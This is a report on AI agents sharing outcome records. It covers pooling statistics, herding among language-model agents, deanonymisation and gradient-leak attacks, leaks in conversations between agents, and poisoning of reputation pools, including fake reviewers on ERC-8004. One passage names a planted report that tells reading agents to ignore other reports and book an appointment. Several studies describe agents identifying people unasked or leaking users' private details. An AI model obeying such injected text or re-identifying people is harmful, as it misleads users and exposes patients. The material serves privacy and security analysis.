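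Other people's reports remain the better guide for longer when people are more alike. If the two halves enjoyed 60% and 40% of their meals, the user's own record wouldn't overtake the 50 reports until the seventeenth meal. For a web service that works the same way for every caller, the agent's own record might never overtake a large pool.

A bigger pool helps little. A million reports would reduce the error only from 0.045 to 0.04, because the agent still wouldn't know which half its user belonged to. But 25 reports from customers known to share the user's taste would reduce it to 0.21/25, or 0.0084. A few reports from similar people can help more than any number from people in general, but finding similar people requires personal details.

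### Choosing among the town's practices

A patient in the hypothetical town who has just injured a knee for the first time has no record of their own to go by. How much the pool helps this patient depends on how much the 20 practices differ. The table assumes that the practices' true recovery rates follow a bell curve centered on 50%, and that the agent picks the practice whose 50 recorded patients had the highest recovery rate.

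| Standard deviation of the practices' true rates | Recorded rate of the practice that looks best | True rate of that practice | True rate of the best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 64% | 51% | 54% |
| 5 points | 66% | 55% | 59% |
| 10 points | 73% | 65% | 69% |

A patient who chose a practice at random would have a 50% chance of recovery. If the practices differ widely, using the pooled outcomes would raise this to 65%, and the noise that a trusted server adds for privacy would lower it by less than one percentage point. The improvement is a large benefit for someone who can't work until the knee heals.

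If the practices are nearly alike, pooling outcomes raises the user's chance of healing by about one percentage point. One practice still appears to heal 64% of its patients, because the luckiest of 20 will always look better than the rest. An agent that took this figure at face value might send its user across town, or pay more, for almost no benefit. It should adjust every recorded rate towards the average, and adjust it more when practices differ less.

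These gains are for a single patient, and the practice with the best record can't treat all 1,000 patients. If every practice could double its intake, the ten with the best records could treat the whole town. In the case with the widest differences, the town's recovery rate would then rise from 50% to about 56%. If no practice could take more patients, pooling outcomes would mostly change which patients got the good practices.

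### What sharing added in the simulated market

Hong and colleagues tested sharing directly in their simulated shopping market. Their main experiment had used private records of past outcomes. Those records roughly halved the exaggerating platforms' share of first places, which is evidence for keeping records but not for pooling them.

In another experiment, the team varied how many users shared a history. The 12 simulated users came in six types, such as novices who wanted advice, with two users of each type. In the first 50 rounds, or about four requests per user, the exaggerators won 73.2% of first places when agents kept no history and 56.7% when each user had a private one. They won 47.6% when users of the same type shared a history and 39.3% when all 12 users did.

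Sharing had this effect because a single purchase rarely exposed a platform that exaggerated. Of the purchases from these platforms, 41.5% still earned the highest mark for reliability, and about half earned a middling one. In one case, an agent had records of a platform selling a bass case heavier than promised, a cable stiffer than suggested and a guitar clamp less secure than implied. When the platform later offered a "perfect" tuner, the agent cited this history and ranked the offer second. A dozen shoppers can make three such purchases from one platform in a few rounds, while a lone shopper might take a long time.

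The advantage of sharing soon disappeared. By rounds 101–200, when each user had made roughly 8 to 17 requests, the exaggerators' shares under the three kinds of history differed by at most 4.6 percentage points. Over the whole run, the kind of history made little difference to how often users bought the item that suited them. The rate was 50.24% with one shared history, 50.49% with private histories, and 51.36% with histories shared among users of the same type.

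This is good evidence that agents with frequent shoppers can learn on their own which platforms exaggerate. It is weaker evidence that pooling doesn't improve purchases. The first 50 rounds made up only 4% of the run, so an early gain might not show in the overall average. Agents also kept only the latest ten records for each platform in every condition, so the shared history filled up sooner but never held more than a full private one. The records covered only whether a platform's claims were accurate. A pool that also recorded which products had pleased which kinds of shopper might have led to better purchases.

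The simulation also favored private histories more than a real market would, because the platforms never changed how they pitched and old records stayed useful. If an honest seller began to exaggerate, agents that pooled records would notice sooner. However, all the feedback was honest, which favored pooling, since a false record in a shared history would have misled 12 users instead of one. The size of the benefit from keeping any records is uncertain too. Keeping them raised purchases of the right item by 5.8 points in the main experiment, but by only 1.3 to 2.8 points when the team moved the products between platforms or repeated the test in one product category with different language models.

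### How a market gives up on a good firm

Agents in that market saw an offer from every platform in every round. But an agent looking for a caterer or a physiotherapist has to decide whom to approach, and a firm that nobody approaches produces no outcomes. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

In the model, customers arrive one at a time, each with a need that a firm either meets or doesn't. The firm meets the need only if it passes every one of a series of checks, which the paper calls screens. For a caterer, these might be whether the date is free, whether the kitchen can handle a guest's allergy and whether the food is good. An agent can pay to inspect some screens before buying, but it discovers the others only afterwards. The results go into a record that every later customer can read.

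If one payment covers the whole inspection, approaching a firm has an expected value of

$$VQ - P - \frac{c}{\pi}$$

for each time the firm passes. Here *V* is what meeting the need is worth to the customer, *P* is the price and *c* is the cost of an inspection. The record supplies the other two numbers. π is the estimated chance that the firm will pass inspection, and *Q* is the chance that a firm that has passed will then meet the need. The best strategy is to approach firms in order of this value, buy from the first that passes, and ignore any firm whose value isn't positive.

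In the long run, either customers keep approaching a firm until its record is accurate, or its record becomes so poor that even the customer with the most to gain stays away. In the second case, no one produces the new results that could correct the record, so the firm never recovers. Lucier and colleagues call such a firm "lost", and it may be a good firm that had bad luck early on.

Suppose a new physiotherapy practice opens in a village with no other. Recovery is worth $1,000 to each patient, insurance pays for treatment, and a first assessment costs the patient $200. Patients think the practice can treat either 99% or 1% of knee injuries, and that both are equally likely. It can actually treat 99%, and half the patients it treats recover.

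The first patient estimates π at 0.5, so a visit is worth 1,000 × 0.5 − 200/0.5, or $100. The practice has a 1% chance of turning this patient away, in which case the next patient's estimate of π falls to 0.02 and nobody comes again. If we also count bad luck with later patients, the village has a 1/99 chance, or about 1%, of losing this good practice.

Now suppose the practice adds a strength test to the assessment. A third of the patients it could treat fail the test. None of them would have recovered, so the test spares them useless treatment and raises the chance of recovery among those who pass to 75%. But even this good practice now passes only 66% of the patients who come. If the pool shows only that the first patient failed the assessment, the next patient's estimate of π falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A visit is then worth about −$400, so no more patients come.

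| Assessment | What the pool shares | Chance that the village loses the good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pass or fail | 1% |
| With strength test | Pass or fail | At least 34% |
| With strength test | Which check the patient failed | 1% |

The last row differs because only patients whom the practice can treat reach the strength test. A patient who fails the test therefore shows that the practice treats knees, which gives the next patient more reason to visit. If reports leave out that the patient failed at the strength test, each later patient misses a visit worth $295 on average, even though everyone reported honestly and decided sensibly. The numbers come from a proof by Lucier and colleagues, but the dollar units and the knee example were added here.

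The researchers also simulated a market with 15 firms, five screens and 5,000 customers. When agents could inspect all five screens before buying, an average of 13.3 firms survived if the record showed the result of each screen, compared with 6.7 if it showed only an overall pass or fail. Firms typically passed all five screens about 13% of the time, so a pass-or-fail record consisted mostly of unexplained failures. The estimated benefit per customer was 0.92 with the full results and 0.76 with the pass-or-fail record, on a scale where meeting a need was worth between 0.5 and 2.

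This strengthens the case for sharing reasons as well as scores, but it doesn't require agents to publish their conversations. In the model, later customers need only a count of passes and failures for each screen at each firm. Supporters of sharing only totals could accept such counts, although Lucier and colleagues warn that counts can still reveal sensitive information.

Lower inspection costs always improved learning in the model, because they made customers more willing to give a firm with a poor record another chance. Nearly all the simulated firms survived at the lowest inspection cost, and most were lost at the highest. Checking a web page takes an agent almost no time or money, so good online services should rarely disappear this way. But trying a physiotherapist takes eight weeks, so the operator of a pool could pay some patients to try practices with few or poor results, much as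 Lucier and colleagues suggest that platforms might subsidise search.

The model assumes that reports are truthful and, in its basic form, that a firm is equally likely to suit any customer. Its main results also assume fixed prices. When firms can set their own prices, more thorough checks leave fewer suitable firms competing for each customer, and the researchers found cases where customers were worse off even though no firm was lost.

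The same problem affects the estimates for the town, which assumed that each practice had 50 outcomes. Patients had spread out evenly because their agents weren't yet reading a pool. A practice that heals 65% of its patients has a 35% chance of failing the first one, and if every agent then avoids the practice, it may never get a second patient.

### Patients who tested lithium together

People with ALS, a fatal disease that gradually paralyses the body, have pooled outcomes to help decide whether to take lithium, a cheap drug for bipolar disorder. Italian researchers had reported that lithium slowed ALS, but they had compared only 16 patients who took it with 28 who didn't. Many patients couldn't wait years for a larger trial and persuaded their doctors to prescribe the drug.

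In *Video Q&A*, Wicks (2014), who was a vice president of PatientsLikeMe, describes what happened next on the website, where members track their illnesses and can see one another's data. A patient in Brazil and a carer in the United States began collecting results in online spreadsheets. Within about six months, 160 patients were taking lithium, ten times as many as in the Italian study. PatientsLikeMe then built better tools for recording the results. Members could measure their own decline with the questionnaire that doctors use in ALS trials, and patients' scores correlate with clinicians' at above 0.9.

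Swan (2012) reports in *Crowdsourced Health Research Studies* that 348 members of PatientsLikeMe started taking lithium. The company had data on 149 who took it for at least two months, including 78 who took it for a year. Its researchers compared each of the 149 with three members who hadn't taken the drug, 447 in total. Patients who seek out an experimental drug may differ from other patients, so an algorithm chose comparison patients whose disease had followed the most similar course. The researchers found that lithium did not slow the disease. PatientsLikeMe announced preliminary results before the first randomised trial had begun recruiting, and Swan reports that later randomised trials had the same result.

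The pool thus corrected a misleading study early enough to help people decide whether to take an unproven drug. But this is a single case, and the patients were unusually motivated and could reliably measure their own condition. The main comparison included fewer than half of those who started on lithium, and the rest may have done better or worse. Personal agents that recorded outcomes automatically might lose track of fewer people.

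The study also relied on patients' scores over time, rather than a single yes or no from each, and on data from people who hadn't taken the drug. PatientsLikeMe's *Does It Work?* asked ALS patients to contribute data whether or not they used lithium. To distinguish good practices from those with easier patients, the town's pool would likewise need to include how each knee was doing before treatment, and ideally how similar knees did without treatment.

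Even a careful comparison gives an average, which may hide a group that benefits. When researchers later reanalysed lithium trials by genotype, the drug again made no difference overall, but carriers of one gene variant seemed to live longer on it. Nobody could have found this in a pool without genetic data.

Pooling can also interfere with randomised trials, which provide better evidence. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* reports that some trial patients compared side effects online to work out who was getting the real drug. Agents could compare side effects much faster, which would make it harder to keep participants from knowing what they were taking.

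### When agents follow one another

Each ALS patient reported something new because they observed their own illness. Reports add less information if people choose and praise what others have already praised. Economists call this herding, and it can make a large pool much less informative than its size suggests.

The best-known experiment on herding is the Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided among eight "worlds" and saw how often people in their world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, partly because of who happened to arrive first.

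Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed data on 14,000 users of the Music Lab. The download counts shown to users influenced which songs they listened to, but not which ones they downloaded after listening. So people still judged the songs for themselves, but many good songs were never heard. The lost firms in Lucier and colleagues' model have the same problem.

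Undeserved praise may be harder to correct than undeserved criticism. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment involving more than 100,000 comments on a website, in which researchers secretly gave new comments a single positive or negative vote. An initial positive vote made further positive votes more likely. An initial negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough positive ones to cancel them out.

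In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab with agents based on 13 language models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles in random order. Others saw the titles sorted by popularity. A third group saw no counts, so its choices showed how appealing the songs were to agents judging independently.

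The counts moved agents much further from independent judgement than they had moved people. On Hashemi and colleagues' measure, the average effect on agents was about nine times the effect on people when songs were in random order, and four times when the lists were sorted. With sorted lists, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' recommendations better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models.

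People also recovered from bad starts more reliably than the language models did. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The models showed no consistent improvement. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level when the lists were sorted. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to herd less on simple tasks like this one, but they found that models that herded less didn't necessarily correct their mistakes. The comparison with people is rough because people listened to the songs, while the models only read the lyrics.

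*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) casts doubt on earlier evidence of herding among language models. In the experiment it re-examined, an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had supposedly picked each answer. The models often recognised this as a test of conformity. When agents discussed the question instead, herding shrank, and in some versions it vanished. Hashemi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using counts of other agents' real choices. Their agents still saw plain counts, but agents using a pool would too, so the experiment is a better guide to pools than a discussion would be.

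A larger difference is that their agents saw recommendations, not outcomes. A practice's popularity has little effect on whether a knee heals, so each new patient provides fresh evidence, and agents will eventually discover that a practice is overrated if it keeps getting patients. Outcome data should therefore correct undeserved popularity better than recommendations do. Satisfaction scores may correct it less well than records of kept promises, because a practice's reputation can affect how pleased people feel. Neither can help a good practice that patients have stopped visiting, because it produces no new data.

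A pool's operator can reduce herding by changing what agents see. Sorting songs by popularity moved agents further from independent judgement in 12 of the 13 models, so a pool could list practices in random order. Agents also herded less when they could examine 12 songs instead of four. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a platform could delay showing totals so that early choices don't influence later ones. In the town, the operator could hide the results until every practice had ten outcomes. This would protect good practices from an unlucky start, but at least the first 200 patients would choose without the pool's help.

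## Whether shared outcomes can be traced to the people behind them

Someone choosing a physiotherapist learns most from patients like themselves, but the details that show which patients are alike can also identify those patients. GovTech Singapore's *Measuring Privacy Risks* lists three privacy risks. Re-identification means working out who a record belongs to. Attribute inference means deducing a private fact about someone, such as their income, even without learning their name. Membership disclosure means learning that a person is in the data at all, which is harmful if the data come from an addiction clinic, for example. How easily an outsider can do any of these depends on what the agents share.

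### Matching records without names

In 2006 the film rental company Netflix published about 100 million ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Netflix had replaced the usernames with random numbers. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008) that subscribers could still be identified. Some had also publicly rated films on IMDb under their own names. Few people have seen the same handful of obscure films, so a few similar ratings could pick out one subscriber's record. The rest of the record exposed films the person had never mentioned in public, and from these the researchers inferred political preferences. The method worked even when some of the ratings were wrong.

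Computer scientists call this a linkage attack, and agents' records would be more vulnerable to it than film ratings were. Netflix's data contained about 208 ratings per subscriber. An agent that recorded twenty outcomes a week would pass that number in 11 weeks, and many of its records would include a time and a place. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which four points of time and place were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset. The six appointments in the physiotherapy record were all at one practice, so they narrow the search less than six at different places would, but a year of visits to dentists, hotels and restaurants would identify a person almost as well as a name.

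AI agents have made the attack easier. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with the least information about each person. Agents identified 79.2% of people, while a conventional matching program identified 56.0%. In other tests, agents linked anonymous data to individuals without being asked. An agent searching a pool for a good practice might therefore identify some of the patients by accident.

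The only reliable defence is not to publish full records. Other agents then can't investigate questions nobody had thought of, unless they can have their questions run on the unpublished records, as in a data cooperative. The attack most weakens the case for an open pool, where anyone can copy the records and match them with data that leak years later.

### Identifying the writer of a report

Agents in an open pool could publish short reports instead, but language models can also identify people from ordinary text. Lermen and colleagues built a four-step attack. A model first extracts clues from someone's posts, such as their job, city and hobbies. A search then finds the most similar profiles among thousands of candidates. A stronger model compares these profiles and picks the most likely match. Finally, the attacker ranks the matches by confidence and drops those with low confidence.

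The researchers also gave an AI agent with web access summaries of posts by 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, without names or links, and asked it to identify the users. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. However, all these users had linked their forum profile to their LinkedIn page, and people who do that probably reveal more in their posts than those who want to stay anonymous.

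Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues more closely resembles a pool of reports. They took 9,781 people who discussed films in different communities on Reddit, and treated each person's posts in the largest community as if they came from a separate account. They reduced the posts to film reviews and tried to match the accounts. When they required 90% of the matches to be right, they matched the accounts of 8.5% of the people. The rate was 3.1% for people who had mentioned only one film in both places, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more. A long series of reports under one pseudonym is therefore unsafe, even though a single report may be fairly safe.

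An attacker can identify people more easily from reports about local services, because there are fewer candidates. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles with forum accounts, Lermen and colleagues identified 55% of people when there were 89,000 candidates and 68% when there were 1,000, again with 90% of matches correct. The hypothetical town has only 1,000 people with agents, and a report on Practice 7 narrows the search to 50. If a fifth of those 50 patients came about a knee and a tenth of the knee patients work nights, a report that mentions both facts probably describes one person, whom a neighbour could identify without AI.

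An insurer or seller may not need a name. Lermen and colleagues mention AutoProfiler, a system of four language-model agents that extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous posts with 85 to 92% accuracy. An insurer could use such attributes to decide which kinds of patients to avoid.

An agent can use a new pseudonym for every report so that nobody can combine its reports into a profile. ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent feedback, instead records the client's address with each piece of feedback. But new pseudonyms don't help much if the reports contain free text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) describes an attack that linked two AI chats by the same person, five months apart, among more than 40,000 conversations. Software that rewrote the text to hide its author made almost no difference.

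Some rewriting tools would also make a pool less accurate. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes one called IncogniText, which changes a text so that readers infer false traits about the writer. If it made a 43-year-old nurse sound like a young footballer, AI agents helping young footballers would draw the wrong conclusion from the nurse's recovery.

A safer report would contain only fixed fields, such as the practice, the type of complaint and whether the patient recovered. But readers would lose most of the reasons that make an open pool attractive, and Cairn couldn't search for reports by meaning. If the pool accepted a new pseudonym with every report, it would also be harder to tell many honest patients from one party posing as many.

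### Subtracting one average from the next

Exact figures can expose a patient who joins a pool, just as they can expose a member who leaves a cooperative. Suppose a pool shows that eight of a practice's first ten patients recovered, and a week later that eight of 11 have. The newest patient didn't recover. If *m* is the recovery rate over *n* reports and *m′* is the rate after one more, the newest outcome is

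$$(n+1)\,m' - n\,m = 11 \times \tfrac{8}{11} - 10 \times \tfrac{8}{10} = 0$$

where 1 would have meant a recovery. A colleague who knows which patient finished treatment that week can now attach a name to the result. Leaving out the number of patients wouldn't help, because one new report can lower a rate from 80% to 72.7% only if there were ten reports before it.

An attacker can work out one patient's outcome without waiting for a new report if the operator answers questions about different groups. If one answer shows that 31 of Practice 7's 50 patients recovered, and another shows that 31 of the 49 who don't work nights recovered, then the one who works nights did not. A rule against publishing figures for fewer than ten patients would allow both answers.

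The operator could wait for several new reports before each update of the figures. If 62% of patients recover, all the patients in a batch of three will have the same result about 29% of the time, and the update will reveal each patient's outcome. With batches of ten, this happens less than 1% of the time, but Practice 7 treats about one patient a week, so its updates would come about ten weeks apart. Even then, someone who knew nine of the ten results could work out the last.

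Adding the noise used in differential privacy also protects against this. The operator could publish one noisy count for each batch of ten patients and never revise it. Each patient's answer would then affect only one published figure, so the protection wouldn't weaken however long the pool ran. But the total for 50 patients would include the noise from five counts. At ε = 1, if half of all patients recovered, the typical error in a practice's recovery rate, including chance variation, would be about 0.095, compared with 0.076 if noise were added only once, to the total.

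Subtraction is most damaging for people who want to share only totals and averages, because they rely on these figures to hide the patients.

### Watching recommendations change

An attacker can also use recommendations to infer what someone bought. In *"You Might Also Like:" Privacy Risks of Collaborative Filtering*, Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues (2011) tested such inferences on Hunch, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Amazon, using lists of items that the same customers tend to buy or enjoy. Suppose an attacker knows from someone's public reviews that they own five unusual books. If a sixth book suddenly rises on the lists for several of the five, a person who owns them all has probably just bought it.

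They also described an attack that uses fake customers, which would be a greater danger to a pool that matched patients with similar ones. If a service recommends clinics based on the five patients most like the person asking, an attacker who knows part of a nurse's medical history could create five fake patients with that same history. Each fake's five closest matches would then probably be the other four fakes and the nurse. In that case, if the service recommends a clinic that isn't in the fakes' history, the nurse must have been there.

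The operator can defend against this by adding noise and by recommending a clinic only if many patients have used it. But the service then takes longer to start recommending new clinics and is worse at finding rare specialists, which is the help patients with unusual problems need most. People who favour sharing only aggregates therefore have to treat each personalised recommendation as another published result, even if nobody sees a table of totals.

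### Reading a patient's details from a model update

If the town used federated learning, each agent's update would be easy to decode, because the agent has only one outcome to learn from. Take a simple model that predicts recovery from three facts about a patient, using one weight for each fact plus a constant. If it predicted a chance of recovery *p* and the outcome was *y* (1 for recovery and 0 for none), a standard training step changes each weight and the constant by

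$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(y-p)\,x_j \qquad\qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(y-p)$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the patient's value for that fact, and η is the step size. Dividing a weight's change by the constant's change gives *x*<sub>j</sub>. Suppose the model gave a patient a 60% chance of recovery, the patient didn't recover, and η is 0.1.

| Part of the model | Change the agent sends | Change divided by the constant's change |
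|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.060 | 1 |
| Age in decades | −0.258 | 4.3 |
| Recent surgery | −0.060 | 1, meaning yes |
| Night work | −0.060 | 1, meaning yes |

Whoever runs the server can work out that the patient is 43, has had surgery and works nights. They can also tell from the negative change in the constant that treatment failed. Training for more steps before replying doesn't hide any of this, because every step is a multiple of the same values.

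Larger models require more work to decode. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) recovered images and text from small batches of examples by starting with random data and adjusting it until the update it produced matched the real one. But *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the strongest attacks relied on information a server wouldn't normally have, and became much weaker without it.

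Someone who sees only the finished model can try to work out whether a particular person's data went into it. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, but this difference is small in large language models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that attacks mostly did little better than guessing, probably because the models were trained on vast amounts of text in which each passage was used only a few times. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built attacks that did better, but in practical settings these distinguished training texts from other texts less than 70% of the time. The risk is higher when a detailed model is trained repeatedly on a small set of records, as one trained on the town's patients might be.

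Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, and noise protects the finished model but makes it somewhat less accurate. Supporters of sharing only aggregates have a better answer to this attack than to subtraction, because they already want agents to use both methods. But federated learning without either method would give the town's patients almost no protection from the server.

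### Inferring a budget from how an agent shops

An agent can also reveal private information through its behaviour. In *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a buyer's agent discussed headphones with a seller's agent for up to four turns. The researchers assigned each of the six users a spending limit between $50 and $500. In one version, the buyer's agent received a description of its user, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or an audiophile with an expensive stereo, but not the limit. In another version, it received only the limit and strict instructions to keep it secret. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay.

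| User's limit | Estimate when the agent had a description | Same conversations with personal details removed | Estimate when the agent had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

A slope of 1.00 means that when the true limit rose by $100, the estimate also rose by about $100 on average. Agents with a secret budget hid it fairly well, with a slope of only 0.21. But agents with a description had no number to hide, and they revealed their users' limits by shopping as those users would. The student's agent questioned whether better headphones were worth another $40. The audiophile's agent asked about technical specifications and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

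Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions can't close this channel, because an agent that shops well for its user has to act on what that user wants. They didn't test this directly, since they never told an agent with a description of its user to keep the user's budget secret. Their main evidence is that estimates barely changed when they removed all mention of jobs, hobbies and money troubles from the conversations. But the edited conversations still contained the agents' reactions to prices, and an agent might be able to hide some of those. When the researchers removed the dollar amounts instead, the model still ranked the six users correctly, but it overestimated every limit and put the audiophile's at $1,390. A single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played every role and shopped for only one product, so the effect could be larger or smaller with other models or products.

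The researchers suggest three defences, none of which they have tested. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request before the seller sees it. The agent could present a different profile in each session. Or many buyers could shop through a shared service, so that no seller could connect a conversation with a person. All three make the agent less able to ask for exactly what its user wants.

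This leak weakens the case for sharing nothing, because an agent that never contributes to a pool still has to talk to sellers. A cooperative might be able to run the shared service. An open pool that published conversations would make the leak worse, since all 20 physiotherapy practices could study how a patient reacted to one practice's prices.

### Leaks in conversations between agents

Agents might also exchange experiences directly, without a pool. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,410 pairings in which an agent that knew many personal details about its user had to complete a task by talking to another agent. One small reasoning model leaked about three times as much private information in six turns as in one, but longer conversations made no difference for another model. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut leaks by about 60% on average and barely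 changed how much necessary information they shared. Telling them to put completing the task above everything else increased leaks by 39%.

Sharma and colleagues found that reasoning models leaked more than similar models without reasoning, but *PrivacyFlow* (2026) reports the opposite for every model family it covers. Choosing a reasoning model is therefore not a reliable defence against leaks.

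Privacy instructions can also increase leaks. Wang and Jiang (2026) tested eight larger models in more than 300 social situations. With no privacy instructions, agents leaked between 14% and 29% of their users' private facts to other users' agents, depending on the model. Giving agents rules and suggested vague phrases made them much less likely to state a secret outright but more likely to hint at one, and overall leaks to other users' agents rose. For example, an agent that would otherwise have said nothing about its user's diet now mentioned "some health considerations". Wang and Jiang suggest that agents should stay silent about a topic when silence is natural, instead of mentioning it vaguely. This favours having agents submit data to a pool through a form with no space for remarks.

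Checking what the user sees isn't enough to catch such leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) reports leaks in 27.2% of final outputs from teams of agents, but in 68.8% of the messages between agents. It used older models such as GPT-4o, so current rates may be very different. Newer agents still make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support and personal productivity, and none completed every task correctly and safely.

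Users can't yet compare products on this because developers have no common test. MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its AI benchmarks, published a first draft of its Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy on 1 October 2026. Rijo reports in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (2026) that the draft sorts 25 risks into five domains and sets out six stages for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. The taxonomy covers what agents collect, keep, pass on and do, not just what they tell their users. MLCommons wants agents to use only the data they need for the user's intended purpose, and aims to have tests based on the taxonomy in 2027.

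In the meantime, developers can have an agent's messages checked before anyone else receives them. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, which can run as a separate gate before an agent acts. It reduces leaks but adds some delay. A gate for a pool could be much simpler than one for email, because it would need to let through only a practice, a complaint and a yes or no.

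## Whether false reports can be kept from misleading agents

A report that contains only a practice, a complaint and a yes or no reveals little about the patient, but anyone can make one up. A dishonest practice could mislead agents in several ways. It could falsely report that competitors' patients didn't recover, or join a group of practices that praise one another and criticize everyone else. It could treat its first patients well, earn a high score and then give worse care. If nobody checks who is reporting, it could pose as 50 patients, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. If reports contain free text, it could write one that instructs the reading agent to ignore the others and book an appointment. All of these except the decline in care are poisoning, which means putting false or harmful reports into a pool to change what other agents do.

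### Liars in a simulated pool

Chard and colleagues tested Cairn, their open pool, against dishonest agents. In each step of their simulation, an agent chose a peer, gave it a task, saw whether the answer was right and rated the peer. Honest agents always answered correctly and rated truthfully. Others gave wrong answers some or all of the time, gave every peer a zero, helped and praised only their own clique, or answered correctly for a while and then stopped.

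Over 100 runs, the final scores of unreliable agents differed from their true success rates by 0.017 on average. Before the simulation ended, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that turned bad, and it caught the rest when the researchers extended the simulation. It also detected cliques as long as they were a minority.

Slander did almost no harm while the slanderers were a minority, but as they approached half of all agents, Cairn suddenly began to classify nearly every honest agent as dishonest. An honest agent's average rating is 0.6 if 40% of raters give it 0 and the rest give it 1, but falls to 0.4 if 60% give it 0. All the honest agents receive the same mixture of ratings, so they all fall below a cut-off of 0.5 at about the same time.

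An attacker may need very few fake reports to outweigh the real ones. Old evidence in Cairn loses its weight within days, so two fake reports in one afternoon would count for more than a year of real ones that arrived weekly. If evidence had a longer half-life, the attacker would need more fake reports.

In the simulation, how well agents detected liars depended on how they chose their peers. Chard and colleagues measured detection with an F1 score, which combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were right, and equals 1 when both are perfect. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they favoured peers with higher scores, but it fell to 0.07 when they dealt only with peers that scored at least 0.5 with reasonable confidence.

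The cause is the same as when a market gives up on a good firm, because agents that avoid a peer also stop getting evidence about it. With the simulation's settings, one fully negative report lowers a new agent's score to about 0.47, which is enough to exclude it. Nobody then gives it another task, so the single report is never confirmed and soon fades. The agents were probably still avoiding most of the liars, so the low F1 score doesn't mean they were being cheated. But an honest agent with one slanderous report would look the same as a liar and have no way to show that the report was false. Agents could prevent this by occasionally giving low-rated peers a task.

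### Fake reviewers on three blockchains

The simulation fixed the number of dishonest agents, but in an open pool one person can add as many reporters as they can afford. Xiong and colleagues measured how often this happens under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent feedback. They collected all the feedback on three blockchains from launch until 13 May 2026.

Anyone posting feedback needs a blockchain account with enough currency to pay the fee. To find fake reviewers, the researchers traced who first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose accounts led back to the same source. They then removed the flagged feedback and counted how many rated agents still had any.

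| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of one piece of feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The test for shared funding may have flagged some honest reviewers, because the paper doesn't mention excluding cryptocurrency exchanges, which send money to many unrelated customers. But much of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote about three-quarters of all the feedback, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. The test can also miss fake reviewers, because it leaves out accounts funded through automated contracts. The researchers traced 80 such accounts on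 Base to one operator. Each gave ten agents a perfect score, and 79 of the accounts did nothing afterwards.

On Ethereum, the manipulation seems to have targeted agents that customers might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the agents with a declared service, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Among agents with a declared service and both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing the flagged reviews lowered the typical score by about 16 points out of 100.

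Changing a score costs almost nothing. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, which was 259 times the cost of one false rating. Where reviewers used a scale of 0 to 100, one extra score of 100 was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90. The standard sets almost no limit on the numbers reviewers can enter, so a single entry of about −155,000 would reduce the most-rated agent's average from 99.9, over 1,552 ratings, to zero.

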